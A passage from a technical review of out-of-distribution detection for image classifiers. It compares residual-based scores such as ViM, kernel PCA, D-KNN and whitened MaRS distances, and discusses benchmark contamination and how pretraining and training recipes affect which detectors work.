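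With the ViT, ViM does slightly worse on Textures, at 95.3%, but better on the other three datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ViT responds strongly to local patches. A texture image may contain patches that resemble the training data without showing a whole object, and so produce features closer to those of the training data than it should.

### OpenImage-O and the cleaner test sets

Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O because they worried that a specialised method could easily do well on a test set with a narrow theme. To measure this, they compared the best of the nine detectors on BiT with the average. The best detector was ahead by 14.4 percentage points on ImageNet-O and 10.5 on Textures, but only 6.1 on iNaturalist and 5.6 on OpenImage-O.

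The images come from the test set of OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photographs gathered without a fixed list of classes. For each of the 125,436 candidates, a classifier proposed the ten most likely ImageNet classes, and labelers saw a similar example image from each class. At least two labelers independently judged whether the photograph belonged to any of the ten, and the dataset includes only images they agreed were OOD. This procedure could miss a known object whose class was not among the ten, which may explain why Bitterwolf and colleagues found a few known objects in the dataset.

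Averaged over OpenImage-O and iNaturalist, the two cleanest of the four test sets, ViM has an AUROC of 90.4% on BiT, slightly below KL Matching at 91.0%. On the ViT, it ties with the Mahalanobis distance at 98.5%. On the other four networks, ViM still comes first, by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. ViM's large lead on BiT therefore depends on Textures and ImageNet-O, unlike its smaller leads on those four networks.

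### Choosing D and α

Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the rest. The residual then has 1,048 dimensions in BiT and 256 in the ViT. The number of classes is a natural choice for D if each class occupies about one dimension, but this choice is impossible when a network has fewer features than classes. For such networks, Wang and colleagues recommend setting D to between one-third and two-thirds of the number of features.

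The fixed value of 512 does not work for smaller networks. A ResNet-18 has exactly 512 features, so no residual would remain, and computing α would mean dividing by zero. The recommended range would instead give a D between 171 and 341. When a network has fewer features than the requested D, pytorch-ood lowers D to half the number of features, but it does not do this when the two are equal.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of D matters by varying it from 600 to 1,400 on BiT and from 384 to 640 on the ViT. The AUROC on each dataset changed little, which suggests that ViM's results depend little on the exact choice of D. The test does not cover very small residual subspaces, because the residual still had 648 dimensions in BiT and 128 in the ViT at the largest values of D.

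They also multiplied α by factors between 0.2 and 3, where a larger factor gives the residual more weight relative to the logits. It was easy to find a factor that helped on one kind of OOD data but hard to find one that helped on all four datasets, and leaving α unchanged worked best overall. This supports the default for BiT and the ViT on these datasets. Someone who expects mostly texture-like images, or mostly new species of plants, might do better with another value, but would need representative OOD examples to choose it.

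### Computing cost and limits

Once a network has produced an image's features, ViM needs very little computation. On a CPU, Wang and colleagues scored the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O in 1.5 seconds with ViM, 250 seconds with KL Matching and 2,135 seconds with the Mahalanobis distance. ViM therefore took less than 0.1 milliseconds per image, and the Mahalanobis distance took about 120.

The gap in running time between ViM and the Mahalanobis distance is probably due mostly to the implementation. In a network with 2,048 features and D = 1,000, computing the residual takes about 2.1 million multiplications, roughly as many as the classification head. Multiplying the difference from each of 1,000 class means by the full inverse covariance matrix takes about 4.2 billion, which is in line with the measured times. Whitening the feature once and then computing ordinary distances to whitened class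 means would take only about 6.2 million. ViM would still need fewer multiplications, but by a factor of about three instead of more than a thousand. Neither method has to store the training features, as a nearest-neighbour detector does.

Wang and colleagues note that ViM gains less on OOD data with small residuals, such as iNaturalist on BiT, and that the quality of the existing features limits what ViM can detect, because it does not retrain the network. If a network gives an unfamiliar image a short residual and a large logit for some known class, both terms of the sum are low, and no choice of α will make the image stand out.

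## Measuring the residual: length, angle or whitened distance

ViM measures the residual by its length, but there are other ways to turn a residual into a score. Let r be the residual of a feature x, and let Σ_r be the covariance matrix of the residuals of ID images. The main options are:

| Score | Formula | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Length | ‖r‖ | The residual is long |
| Relative length | ‖r‖ / ‖x‖ | The residual is a large share of the feature |
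| Whitened distance | √(rᵀΣ_r⁻¹r) | The residual is long in directions where ID residuals hardly vary |
| Nearest neighbours | ‖r − r_k‖, where r_k is the k-th nearest ID residual | Few ID residuals are similar |

A score can also ignore length and use only the residual's direction, as Yang and colleagues do in CORE. Another option is to replace the flat principal subspace with a curved surface, so that r is the error of a nonlinear reconstruction.

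### Length times the sine of an angle

Guan and colleagues, in *Revisit PCA based Technique for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that the length of the PCA residual barely separated ID from OOD images for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They kept 256 of the 2,048 components. To find out why, they split the length into two factors:

‖(I − UUᵀ)(x − μ)‖ = ‖x − μ‖ sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the centred feature x − μ and the principal subspace. On all four OOD datasets (iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places), OOD features tended to have larger angles than ID features. But their centred features also tended to be shorter, and the two effects roughly cancelled in the residual's length. For example, a centred ID feature of length 20 at an angle of 30° and a centred OOD feature of length 12 at an angle of 56° both have residuals of length about 10.

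The average squared length of the centred features was 393 for ID images. For the OOD datasets, Guan and colleagues computed upper bounds of 334 to 388, because the features have skewed distributions. They did not need this correction, since a sample average estimates the mean squared length whatever the shape of the distribution. But the correction only raises the OOD figures, so their conclusion that OOD features vary less still holds, though they do not explain why.

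Their remedy is to divide the residual's length by the length of the whole feature, ‖x‖. Dividing by ‖x − μ‖ would give exactly sin θ. If both are measured from the same origin, NECO's ratio is cos θ and would rank images the same way.

The relative length still separated the two groups only weakly, so they multiplied it into an existing score. With the energy score, the product is

(1 − ‖r‖/‖x‖) · log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

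and low values indicate OOD inputs. The same factor raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 82.0% to 84.6%. It raised that of ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, from 93.0% to 95.8%. With ReAct, the AUROC rose by 6.2 percentage points on Textures and by less than 2 on each of the other datasets. As with ViM, the weight of the residual depends on the overall level of the logits.

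In Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain length had an average AUROC between 84% and 93% on six networks. This is compatible with the weaker result above, because they used other OOD datasets and kept more components.

### Scaling features and bending the subspace

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested plain PCA on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the same four OOD datasets. Scoring inputs by the residual's length gave an AUROC of 87.8% on Textures but only 45% to 52% on the other three. They suspected that a linear subspace was poorly suited to separating ID from OOD features, and tried two changes.

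The first is to scale every feature to length one before running PCA. They describe this as a cosine kernel, because the inner product of two scaled features is the cosine of the angle between them. The second change adds a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ ‖x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖‖²)

A kernel acts as an inner product in another space, usually one with many more dimensions, and kernel PCA finds the principal components in that space. A flat subspace there can correspond to a curved surface in the original space. To reduce computation, Fang and colleagues approximate the Gaussian kernel with random Fourier features. They replace each scaled feature x with 4,096 numbers of the form cos(ωᵢᵀx + uᵢ), where ωᵢ and uᵢ are random but fixed, and run ordinary PCA on the result.

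| Score | Textures AUROC (%) | Average AUROC over four OOD datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA residual | 87.8 | 57.5 |
| Gaussian kernel without scaling | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| Length-one scaling, then PCA | 98.3 | 83.9 |
| Length-one scaling, then Gaussian kernel PCA | 98.1 | 87.5 |
| Nearest neighbours on length-one features | 97.1 | 85.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the scaling, which adds 26 percentage points, while the Gaussian kernel adds less than four. The large gain from scaling fits Guan and colleagues' diagnosis that differences in length were hiding the signal. A Laplacian kernel lowered the scaled version's average to 80.6% and a polynomial kernel lowered it to 78.0%, so a curved surface does not always help.

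Without scaling the features to length one, the Gaussian kernel does no better than guessing, possibly because γ is too large. Too large a γ makes the mapped features all nearly perpendicular to one another, so PCA finds no structure in them. Unscaled features lie much further apart than scaled ones, so a γ that suits scaled features could easily be too large for unscaled ones.

The kernel detector is also much faster than a nearest-neighbour search and needs much less storage. It took 0.086 milliseconds per image and used 29 MiB, compared with 15.6 milliseconds and about 20 GiB for the search, which has to keep all 1.28 million training features.

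The accuracy advantage of Fang and colleagues' residual over the relative length depends on the method it is combined with. They used the same product as Guan and colleagues, with their own residual in place of the relative length. With the energy score, the average AUROC was 92.6%, compared with 88.8% for the relative length. With ReAct, the two were almost equal, at 96.0% and 95.8%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the kernels by hand and tuned the parameters carefully. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an extended paper under the same main title, explores kernels learned from data.

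### Searching for neighbours in each subspace

Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score uses the whole feature, so the principal part can drown out the residual. To measure the imbalance, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, divide the variance in the principal subspace by the variance outside it:

ρ = (λ₁ + … + λ_D) / (λ_{D+1} + … + λ_N)

For a WideResNet, the ratio was 28.27 on CIFAR-10 and 490.42 on CIFAR-100, so the residual held 3.4% and 0.2% of the variance, respectively. The CIFAR-100 figure does not match the paper's stated method, which sets D on that dataset so that the principal subspace keeps 95% of the variance. That rule would give a ratio of about 19.

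Suppose an ID image lies 0.5 from its nearest neighbour in the principal subspace and 0.02 from it in the residual subspace. The total distance is √(0.5² + 0.02²) = 0.500. An unfamiliar image with the same principal distance but a residual distance of 0.1 has a total distance of 0.510. Its residual distance is five times as large, but its total distance is only 2% larger.

The detector, D-KNN, scales features to length one and splits them into two parts. It adds the mean feature back to each part and rescales the sum to length one. A longer residual turns the sum further away from the mean, so rescaling preserves some information about the residual's length. D-KNN then searches for neighbours in each part separately, subtracts the ID mean from each of the two distances, divides by the ID standard deviation, and averages the results.

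| ID data and network | Nearest neighbours, AUROC / FPR95 (%) | D-KNN, AUROC / FPR95 (%) | ViM, AUROC / FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.7 / 30.3 | 96.6 / 17.5 | 96.5 / 18.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 91.5 / 36.8 | 93.7 / 26.7 | 67.6 / 86.2 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 83.9 / 57.1 | 85.2 / 54.6 | 84.1 / 64.0 |

D-KNN improves on ordinary nearest-neighbour search in all three cases. On CIFAR-10 it barely beats ViM, although the paper's text names the energy score, with an FPR95 of 23.3%, as the best competitor. On ImageNet, ReAct's FPR95 of 53.6% is slightly lower than D-KNN's.

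Peng and colleagues emphasise their result on handwritten digits, where D-KNN cut the FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. They present this as fixing a general weakness in detecting simple images, but the weakness is limited to certain detectors, including nearest-neighbour search. Many others don't have it. On the same digits, the energy score already had an FPR95 of 0.01%, and the maximum softmax probability had 2.8%.

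The D-KNN abstract reports that the AUROC on images with Gaussian noise rose from 79.7% to 94.9%. The lower figure is for the maximum softmax probability, and an ordinary nearest-neighbour search reached 93.4%. Over seven kinds of corruption, D-KNN averaged 87.7% and the ordinary search 86.4%. The corrupted images show known classes, so detecting them is useful only if the detector is meant to flag covariate shift.

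On ImageNet, D-KNN beat the ordinary search by 5.9 percentage points on iNaturalist but lost to it on Textures (95.6% against 97.2%) and ImageNet-O (79.1% against 84.0%), the two datasets on which the residual helped ViM most with BiT. Peng and colleagues do not report the residual distance alone, so their results do not show how much it contributes. Their proof that detection errors vanish under complete neural collapse assumes that OOD images have larger average distances than ID images by a fixed amount, which is the point in question.

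### Whitening the residual

Length weights all residual directions equally, even though ID residuals can vary ten times as much in one direction as in another. The whitened distance corrects this by dividing each squared component of the residual by its ID variance. For a PCA residual, it is the partial Mahalanobis distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi computed on the low-variance components.

In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig apply the whitened distance to a nonlinear residual. They train an autoencoder on the features of ID images to compress each feature to 128 numbers and reconstruct it. The residual is the difference between the feature and its reconstruction. Unlike a PCA residual, it is not confined to a smaller subspace, so its covariance matrix has as many dimensions as the feature. The method needs neither class labels nor a classification head.

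They tested it on medical images, using features from a small ViT that they did not retrain. The first ID dataset, MIDOG, contains cell images from tissue slides. Its OOD data come in three groups: the same task with other imaging devices (covariate shift), other cancers and species (near-OOD), and unrelated kinds of cell images (far-OOD). The second test used chest X-rays of adults as ID data and those of children as OOD data. The third used some types of skin lesions as ID data and other types as OOD data. Unlike most photo benchmarks, this evaluation treats covariate shift as something to detect.

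The table gives AUROCs (%). Mahalanobis++ is the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) proposed this scaling because varying feature lengths distort the distance.

| Score | MIDOG, covariate shift | MIDOG, near-OOD | MIDOG, far-OOD | Chest X-ray | Skin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder residual, whitened (MaRS) | 93.43 | 83.43 | 99.98 | 94.00 | 59.24 | 86.01 |
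| Autoencoder residual, plain length | 86.48 | 77.80 | 99.87 | 92.73 | 50.90 | 81.56 |
| PCA residual, plain length | 92.09 | 82.92 | 100.00 | 92.90 | 57.25 | 85.03 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.56 | 83.80 | 99.99 | 93.09 | 57.24 | 85.34 |
| ViM | 45.84 | 47.02 | 76.27 | 59.26 | 58.43 | 57.36 |

Whitening raises the average AUROC of the autoencoder residual by 4.5 percentage points. But when measured by plain length, the autoencoder residual scores 3.5 points below the PCA residual, so MaRS, the whitened version, ends up only one point ahead of plain PCA. Di Salvo and colleagues did not test a whitened PCA residual, which would have shown whether the autoencoder is needed.

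A plain PCA residual works well on the same features, so ViM's low average probably comes from the logit term in its score rather than from its residual. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a linear head to supply the logits ViM needs, and detection using the maximum softmax probability from such a head averaged only 55.8%.

The MaRS paper reports that MaRS is significantly better than Mahalanobis++ (p < 0.05) in a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size. The test uses 15 pairs, from five datasets and three training runs of the autoencoder. Mahalanobis++ involves no random training, so each of its five results appears three times, and the pairs are not independent. The same test on the five average differences in AUROC, two of which favour Mahalanobis++, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.31. The data are compatible with a small advantage for MaRS but do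 not establish one.

The spectral analysis supports the reason for whitening more directly. Fewer than a third of the components of the residual covariance held over 90% of the variance. For each component, Di Salvo and colleagues divided the mean squared value for OOD images by that for ID images. The average ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance components as in the high-variance ones. If OOD residuals were longer by the same factor in every direction, the two averages would be equal. However, the OOD images came from one of the far-OOD sets, where plain length already separates OOD from ID images almost perfectly. The near-OOD data, where whitening gained 5.6 points, would have been more informative.

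MaRS did better than Mahalanobis++ in almost every configuration when both were tested with other backbones on the X-ray and skin datasets. The backbones were ViT and the self-supervised DINOv3, each in a small version with 384 features and a base version with 768. Mahalanobis++ generally got worse as the number of features grew, while MaRS changed less.

These backbones end with a LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers within each feature vector to a common mean and spread. Mahalanobis++ and the PCA residual worked better after this step, but MaRS worked better before it. Di Salvo and colleagues argue that LayerNorm evens out the variances and so suppresses the low-variance directions. This cannot be the full explanation, because whitening removes fixed differences in scale. The difference could also arise because LayerNorm rescales each image by a different amount, which discards information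 about length, or because it changes the errors that the autoencoder learns to minimise.

*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses random weights instead of estimated variances. It mixes and rescales the residual's coordinates at random and measures how far the feature moves. The paper reports an AUROC of 100% on images of skin diseases but doesn't compare it with the result for plain residual length. Another row of the same results lists an AUROC of 99.77% with an FPR95 of 42.04%, which is impossible. If 42% of OOD images score below the top 5% of ID images, at least 2.1% of ID-OOD pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC cannot exceed 97.9%.

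### The cost of whitening

Whitening divides by estimated variances, and errors in the smallest ones distort the distance most. Suppose a low-variance direction has a true variance of 0.01, but a small sample gives an estimate of 0.002. A new ID image lies 0.15 from the mean along this direction, or 1.5 standard deviations. It should add 0.15²/0.01 = 2.25 to the squared distance. With the estimated variance it adds 11.25, as if the image were 3.4 standard deviations from the mean.

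With many dimensions, such errors are unavoidable. Rippel and colleagues note that the estimated covariance matrix is reliable only when there are far more images than dimensions. The skin dataset in the MaRS experiments has 1,535 training images, and the base-size networks have 768 features. Imagine Gaussian data of that size with a true variance of exactly 1 in every direction. According to random matrix theory, the estimated eigenvalues would lie roughly between

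(1 − √(768/1535))² ≈ 0.09 and (1 + √(768/1535))² ≈ 2.9

Whitening would then give some directions about 34 times as much weight as others purely by chance, or about 9 times with 384 features. New ID images would also have an average squared distance of about 1,540 instead of 768. Held-back images can correct the threshold for this inflation, but they cannot correct the arbitrary weights.

Di Salvo and colleagues attribute the decline of Mahalanobis++ in larger networks to this problem, and suggest that taking residuals filters out the excess variability. But MaRS estimates a covariance matrix of the same size. For Gaussian data, the relative error of that estimate depends only on the number of dimensions and the number of images, so using residuals instead of features would not reduce it. The autoencoder may also add error. It was trained on the ID images and probably reconstructs them better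 than new ones, which would make the estimated residual variances too small unless they come from held-out images.

Plain length avoids the problem almost entirely because it requires estimating which directions belong to the residual subspace, but not the variance in each one. This may be why the plain PCA residual is so close to the whitened scores on the medical images.

Shrinkage is the most common remedy for those who do whiten. It replaces the estimated covariance matrix Σ̂ with

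(1 − a) Σ̂ + a (tr Σ̂ / N) I

where tr Σ̂ / N is the average variance. In the two-direction example, a = 0.1 changes the estimates from 1 and 0.002 to 0.95 and 0.052. The ID image then adds only 0.43 to the squared distance, so it no longer causes a false alarm. But an unfamiliar image that lies 0.5 out along the second direction, a true deviation of 5 standard deviations, now adds only 4.8. An ID image 2 standard deviations out along the first direction adds 4.2, nearly as much. Shrinkage suppresses the noise in low-variance directions and part of the signal with it.

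Rippel and colleagues set the shrinkage parameter *a* with the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which minimises the expected squared error of the whole covariance matrix. Large variances dominate that error, so the chosen value may not be best for detection. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that shrinkage made little difference to the overall performance of Rippel and colleagues' detector.

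The number of examples can greatly affect how well the Mahalanobis distance works. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) studies systems that sort users' written requests by intent and should recognise requests of an unknown kind. With five examples per class, the distance performed poorly when the covariance came from only 60 examples. The pseudoinverse is one option in such cases, but it ignores directions with no variance in the sample, so an unfamiliar input could lie far out in one of them without raising its score.

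Another remedy is to whiten only a small subspace. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) uses 16 dimensions per class and adds 0.001 to every variance, which keeps the smallest ones away from zero. Its score ignores everything outside those dimensions. *ReMaD* (2026) also keeps only some directions, but chooses those with the largest variances, on the grounds that small eigenvalues magnify irrelevant features. This is the opposite of what a residual detector does. Keeping only high-variance directions can discard useful information, as it did on Rippel and colleagues' industrial images.

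Even with perfectly estimated variances, hundreds of uninformative directions can hide a difference in a few informative ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) therefore subtracts the squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean from the squared distance to each class mean. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute almost equally to both distances, so their contributions nearly cancel. This helps when a new class differs from the known ones mainly along the directions that separate classes, but it also removes most of the signal that a residual detector uses.

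## Evidence across supervised architectures and training recipes

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own new detectors on networks and test sets they chose. Independent comparisons are a better guide to whether the residual helps on classifiers in general, but only if the test images are really out-of-distribution.

### Known objects in the test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues found few objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes in iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, but many in some other ImageNet test sets. In random samples of 400 images, such objects appeared in 41.6% of SSB-Hard, 57.0% of Species (photographs of living things) and 59.5% of Places. Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest comes from incidental objects, such as a plate beside a table knife.

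A detector that treated the contaminated images exactly like ID images and ranked all the others above every ID image would have an AUROC of 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79.2% on SSB-Hard and about 70% on Places. This limit is approximate, because an image with a known object in the background is unusual for an ID image. Even so, Ben Ammar and colleagues reported an AUROC of 85.4% for the residual on SSB-Hard with a ViT-B/16, and that figure probably comes partly from rejecting known objects.

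Contamination can also penalise the better network. One test image shows a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. The benchmark counted it as a mistake when a ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence, but as a success when a ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples of four test sets and measured FPR95 again with a ViT. FPR95 fell for both the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, but further for the Mahalanobis distance on all four sets. On Species, it dropped by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax probability and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance, and on Places by 19.6 and 26.3. The contaminated images had therefore made the Mahalanobis distance look worse relative to the softmax baseline than it was.

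Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven detectors across many networks on NINCO, their clean test set. Many did not consistently beat the maximum softmax probability. Pretraining on larger datasets generally helped, especially for detectors that use features. But many detectors that worked well on photographs failed on synthetic images that any detector should reject. NINCO leans towards near-OOD data because Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for challenging classes and took 35 of the 64 from Species.

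### One architecture, three kinds of pretraining

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested 296 ViTs on NINCO and the synthetic images. Of these, 222 were trained on labelled images, either from ImageNet-1K alone or first from the larger ImageNet-21K. They differed in augmentation, dropout, weight decay and the learning rate for the final fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The other 74 were CLIP models, pretrained to match images with captions and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

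The best detector depended on the pretraining. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the largest logit had an FPR95 of roughly 45% to 60% on NINCO, while the Mahalanobis distance got below 30% on the best networks. With ImageNet-1K alone, the Mahalanobis distance could still beat the logit-based scores. After CLIP pretraining, its FPR95 was commonly above 90%, and neither it nor ViM improved on the logit-based scores.

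All these networks are ViTs of the same size class, so using a transformer does not guarantee that feature-based detectors will work. Müller and Hein suspect that CLIP's training objective, which compares features by cosine similarity, produces features poorly suited to these detectors. The CLIP networks also differ in their pretraining images and fine-tuning recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

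The learning rate used for fine-tuning also affected detection. For most of the ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of about 0% on the synthetic images after fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.03, its FPR95 was never below 30%. Classification accuracy did not indicate which networks would fail, since some that failed were above 84% accurate and others passed at about 79%. The largest logit detected the synthetic images almost perfectly on all the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

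A Mahalanobis detector can therefore detect difficult out-of-distribution photographs well and still accept images of noise. Müller and Hein got consistently good results on both kinds of image by combining larger weight decay in pretraining with the smaller learning rate in fine-tuning. They suggest that weight decay gives the feature space a useful structure and that fine-tuning with a small learning rate preserves it, but they did not test this directly.

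### When pretraining includes the "unknown" classes

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K may help simply because the dataset contains many of the classes that count as unknown. SSB-Hard and ImageNet-O both take their images from ImageNet-21K, so a good result on them by a network pretrained on that dataset does not show how the network would handle classes it had not seen in pretraining. The same problem affects the ViT and Swin results in the original ViM experiments.

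NINCO is less exposed. Only one of its 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K, and Species was meant to contain only organisms outside ImageNet-21K. That selection was not reliable, however, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found many ImageNet-1K objects in Species. Other NINCO classes, such as foods, may also overlap with ImageNet-21K, because they checked the images only against ImageNet-1K.

Two of Müller and Hein's results suggest that this overlap is not the whole explanation. The Mahalanobis distance could beat the logit-based scores on NINCO even with a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K. Fine-tuning on the known classes also always lowered the distance's FPR95 for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the best of which had reached about 40% before fine-tuning. If the signal came only from pretraining on the unknown classes, further training on the known ones should not have strengthened it.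 Neither result shows how much of the extra gain from ImageNet-21K is due to the overlap.

### What scaling features to length one changes

Müller and Hein later proposed Mahalanobis++, which scales each feature vector to length one. Suppose two images of the same class have the feature vectors (6, 0) and (14, 0). These point in the same direction but lie 8 units apart, and this spread enters the covariance matrix that all the classes share. After scaling, both vectors are (1, 0). Scaling removes much of the outward spread that had made Kamoi and Kobayashi doubt the shared covariance matrix.

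The largest independent test is *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. With smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13, a convolutional network, but in only 61% on ViTs. On ImageNet, Kim and Yoon likewise found a much larger gain on a ResNet-50 than on transformers. A likely reason is that many transformers end with a LayerNorm, which already makes feature lengths similar.

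Mahalanobis++ beat the plain distance on the smaller collections but was not one of the best detectors there. On 47 ImageNet models, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other method, compared with 6% for the plain distance. Much of the plain distance's poor reputation on ImageNet therefore seems to come from feature length rather than from the low-variance directions.

### CNNs trained from scratch and fine-tuned transformers

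Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, including ViM, the residual length and several kinds of reconstruction error. Their ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They used VGG-13s trained from scratch and fine-tuned, pretrained ViTs. Most of these networks came from an earlier benchmark, FD-Shifts. The VGG-13s were trained with three methods that differ in how the network learns to signal uncertainty. One of them, Deep Gamblers, adds an option to abstain.

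The OOD data were scenes, textures and house numbers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted them into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space, so a test set's group could change with the ID dataset. House numbers, for example, were mid-OOD for the CIFAR datasets and far-OOD for TinyImageNet.

They ranked the scores by the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). AUGRC averages the risk of accepting a failure over all cutoffs, as inputs are accepted from most to least familiar, so lower is better. They then used a Friedman test to check whether the scores' average ranks differed by more than chance. Where the ranks did differ, they used pairwise tests to identify the leading group, a set of scores that includes the best-ranked score and in which no two members differ significantly.

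The leading groups looked quite different for the two kinds of network:

| OOD data | VGG-13, trained from scratch | ViT, pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | Mixed, including ViM, PCA reconstruction error, Mahalanobis++ and the largest logit |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Mostly kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual and ViM, among others |

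NNGuide multiplies a logit-based score by the similarity between the input's feature and its nearest training features. CTM is the highest cosine similarity between the input's feature and any class's weight vector, and fDBD measures the feature's distance to the boundaries between classes.

Residual-based scores did well on the ViTs for every kind of OOD data but were much less prominent on VGG-13. Residual and the Mahalanobis distance were in some of the leading groups for far-OOD data when the network was trained with Deep Gamblers, and NECO also appeared fairly often. However, NECO includes the largest logit, so its success there cannot be credited to the residual alone.

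Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier identified the leading groups using pairwise tests uncorrected for the number of comparisons. When they applied a correction, every leading group kept its original members but could gain new ones. The residual's place in the leading groups on the ViTs is therefore more certain than its absence from the leading group on VGG-13.

The difference between the two columns could come from the architecture, the pretraining or both, since the study has no ViT trained from scratch and no pretrained VGG-13. Pretraining is the better-supported explanation, because Müller and Hein could make feature-based detectors succeed or fail by changing the pretraining of a single architecture. Convolutional networks can also benefit from the residual, as BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50d did in the original ViM experiments on ImageNet. But these comparisons do not rule out an additional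 effect of architecture.

The two kinds of network also differed in neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how closely the head's weights line up with the centred class means, using a distance equal to 2 − 2 cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two matrices flattened into vectors. The average distance was 0.03 to 0.13 on VGG-13 (cosines of about 0.94 to 0.98) and 0.85 to 1.27 on the ViTs (cosines of about 0.37 to 0.57).

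Residual scores were more competitive on the less collapsed ViTs, which complicates the explanation by neural collapse. Collapse removes variance from directions outside the span of the class means, so residual scores might be expected to work best in the most collapsed networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that a fine-tuned ViT keeps directions from pretraining that its new task does not need, and that unfamiliar images can still have components along them. A VGG-13 trained on a small dataset may also have low-variance directions, but it has learned fewer features that could produce components along them.

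### Removing the low-variance directions

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also rebuilt each feature from its leading principal components before computing the scores. They used either a single subspace for all images (global projection) or a separate subspace for the class the network predicts, centred on that class's mean (class-predicted projection).

On the convolutional networks, global projection improved the Mahalanobis distance's AUGRC by an average of 24.1, with 50 wins and 14 losses. Projection discards the low-variance directions, so it should have hurt the detector if they carried most of the signal. By comparison, always using CTM on a set of ResNet-18s gave an AUGRC only 2.1 to 3.6 worse than the best detector for each case, so the Mahalanobis distance must have performed very badly without projection. Even with projection, it did not enter any leading group.

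In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, the low-variance components detected house numbers better than the top nine components did. The networks and cutoffs differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But on the CNNs in the newer study, dividing by the smallest variances apparently added more noise than signal, and using the plain length of the residual avoids that division.

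Class-predicted projection gave the PCA reconstruction error its largest improvement. On the convolutional networks, its AUGRC improved by 38.6, with wins in all 32 comparisons, and it joined two more leading groups. On the ViTs, its AUGRC improved by 11.6, with 26 wins and 6 losses, and it went from one leading group to three. Part of the residual's weakness on convolutional networks therefore comes from measuring it from the overall mean rather than from the predicted class.

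Networks with similar patterns of collapse tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. To choose detectors from the network alone, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on eight measures of collapse in VGG-13 and used it to shortlist detectors for ResNet-18s. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between CTM and the best available detector. But the shortlist held about eight of the 22 detectors, and a user would still have to find the best of them. On the 47 ImageNet models and the fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

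### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated the training recipe by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet. Their eight OOD datasets covered near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, digits, clothing and synthetic images. The table shows accuracy and AUROC, averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets, for some of the recipes:

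| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training code with no perturbation | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of an image) | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| timm A2 (a modern combined recipe) | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| timm A1h (a related recipe) | 80.2 | 75.7 |
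| TorchVision 2 (another modern recipe) | 80.9 | 74.3 |

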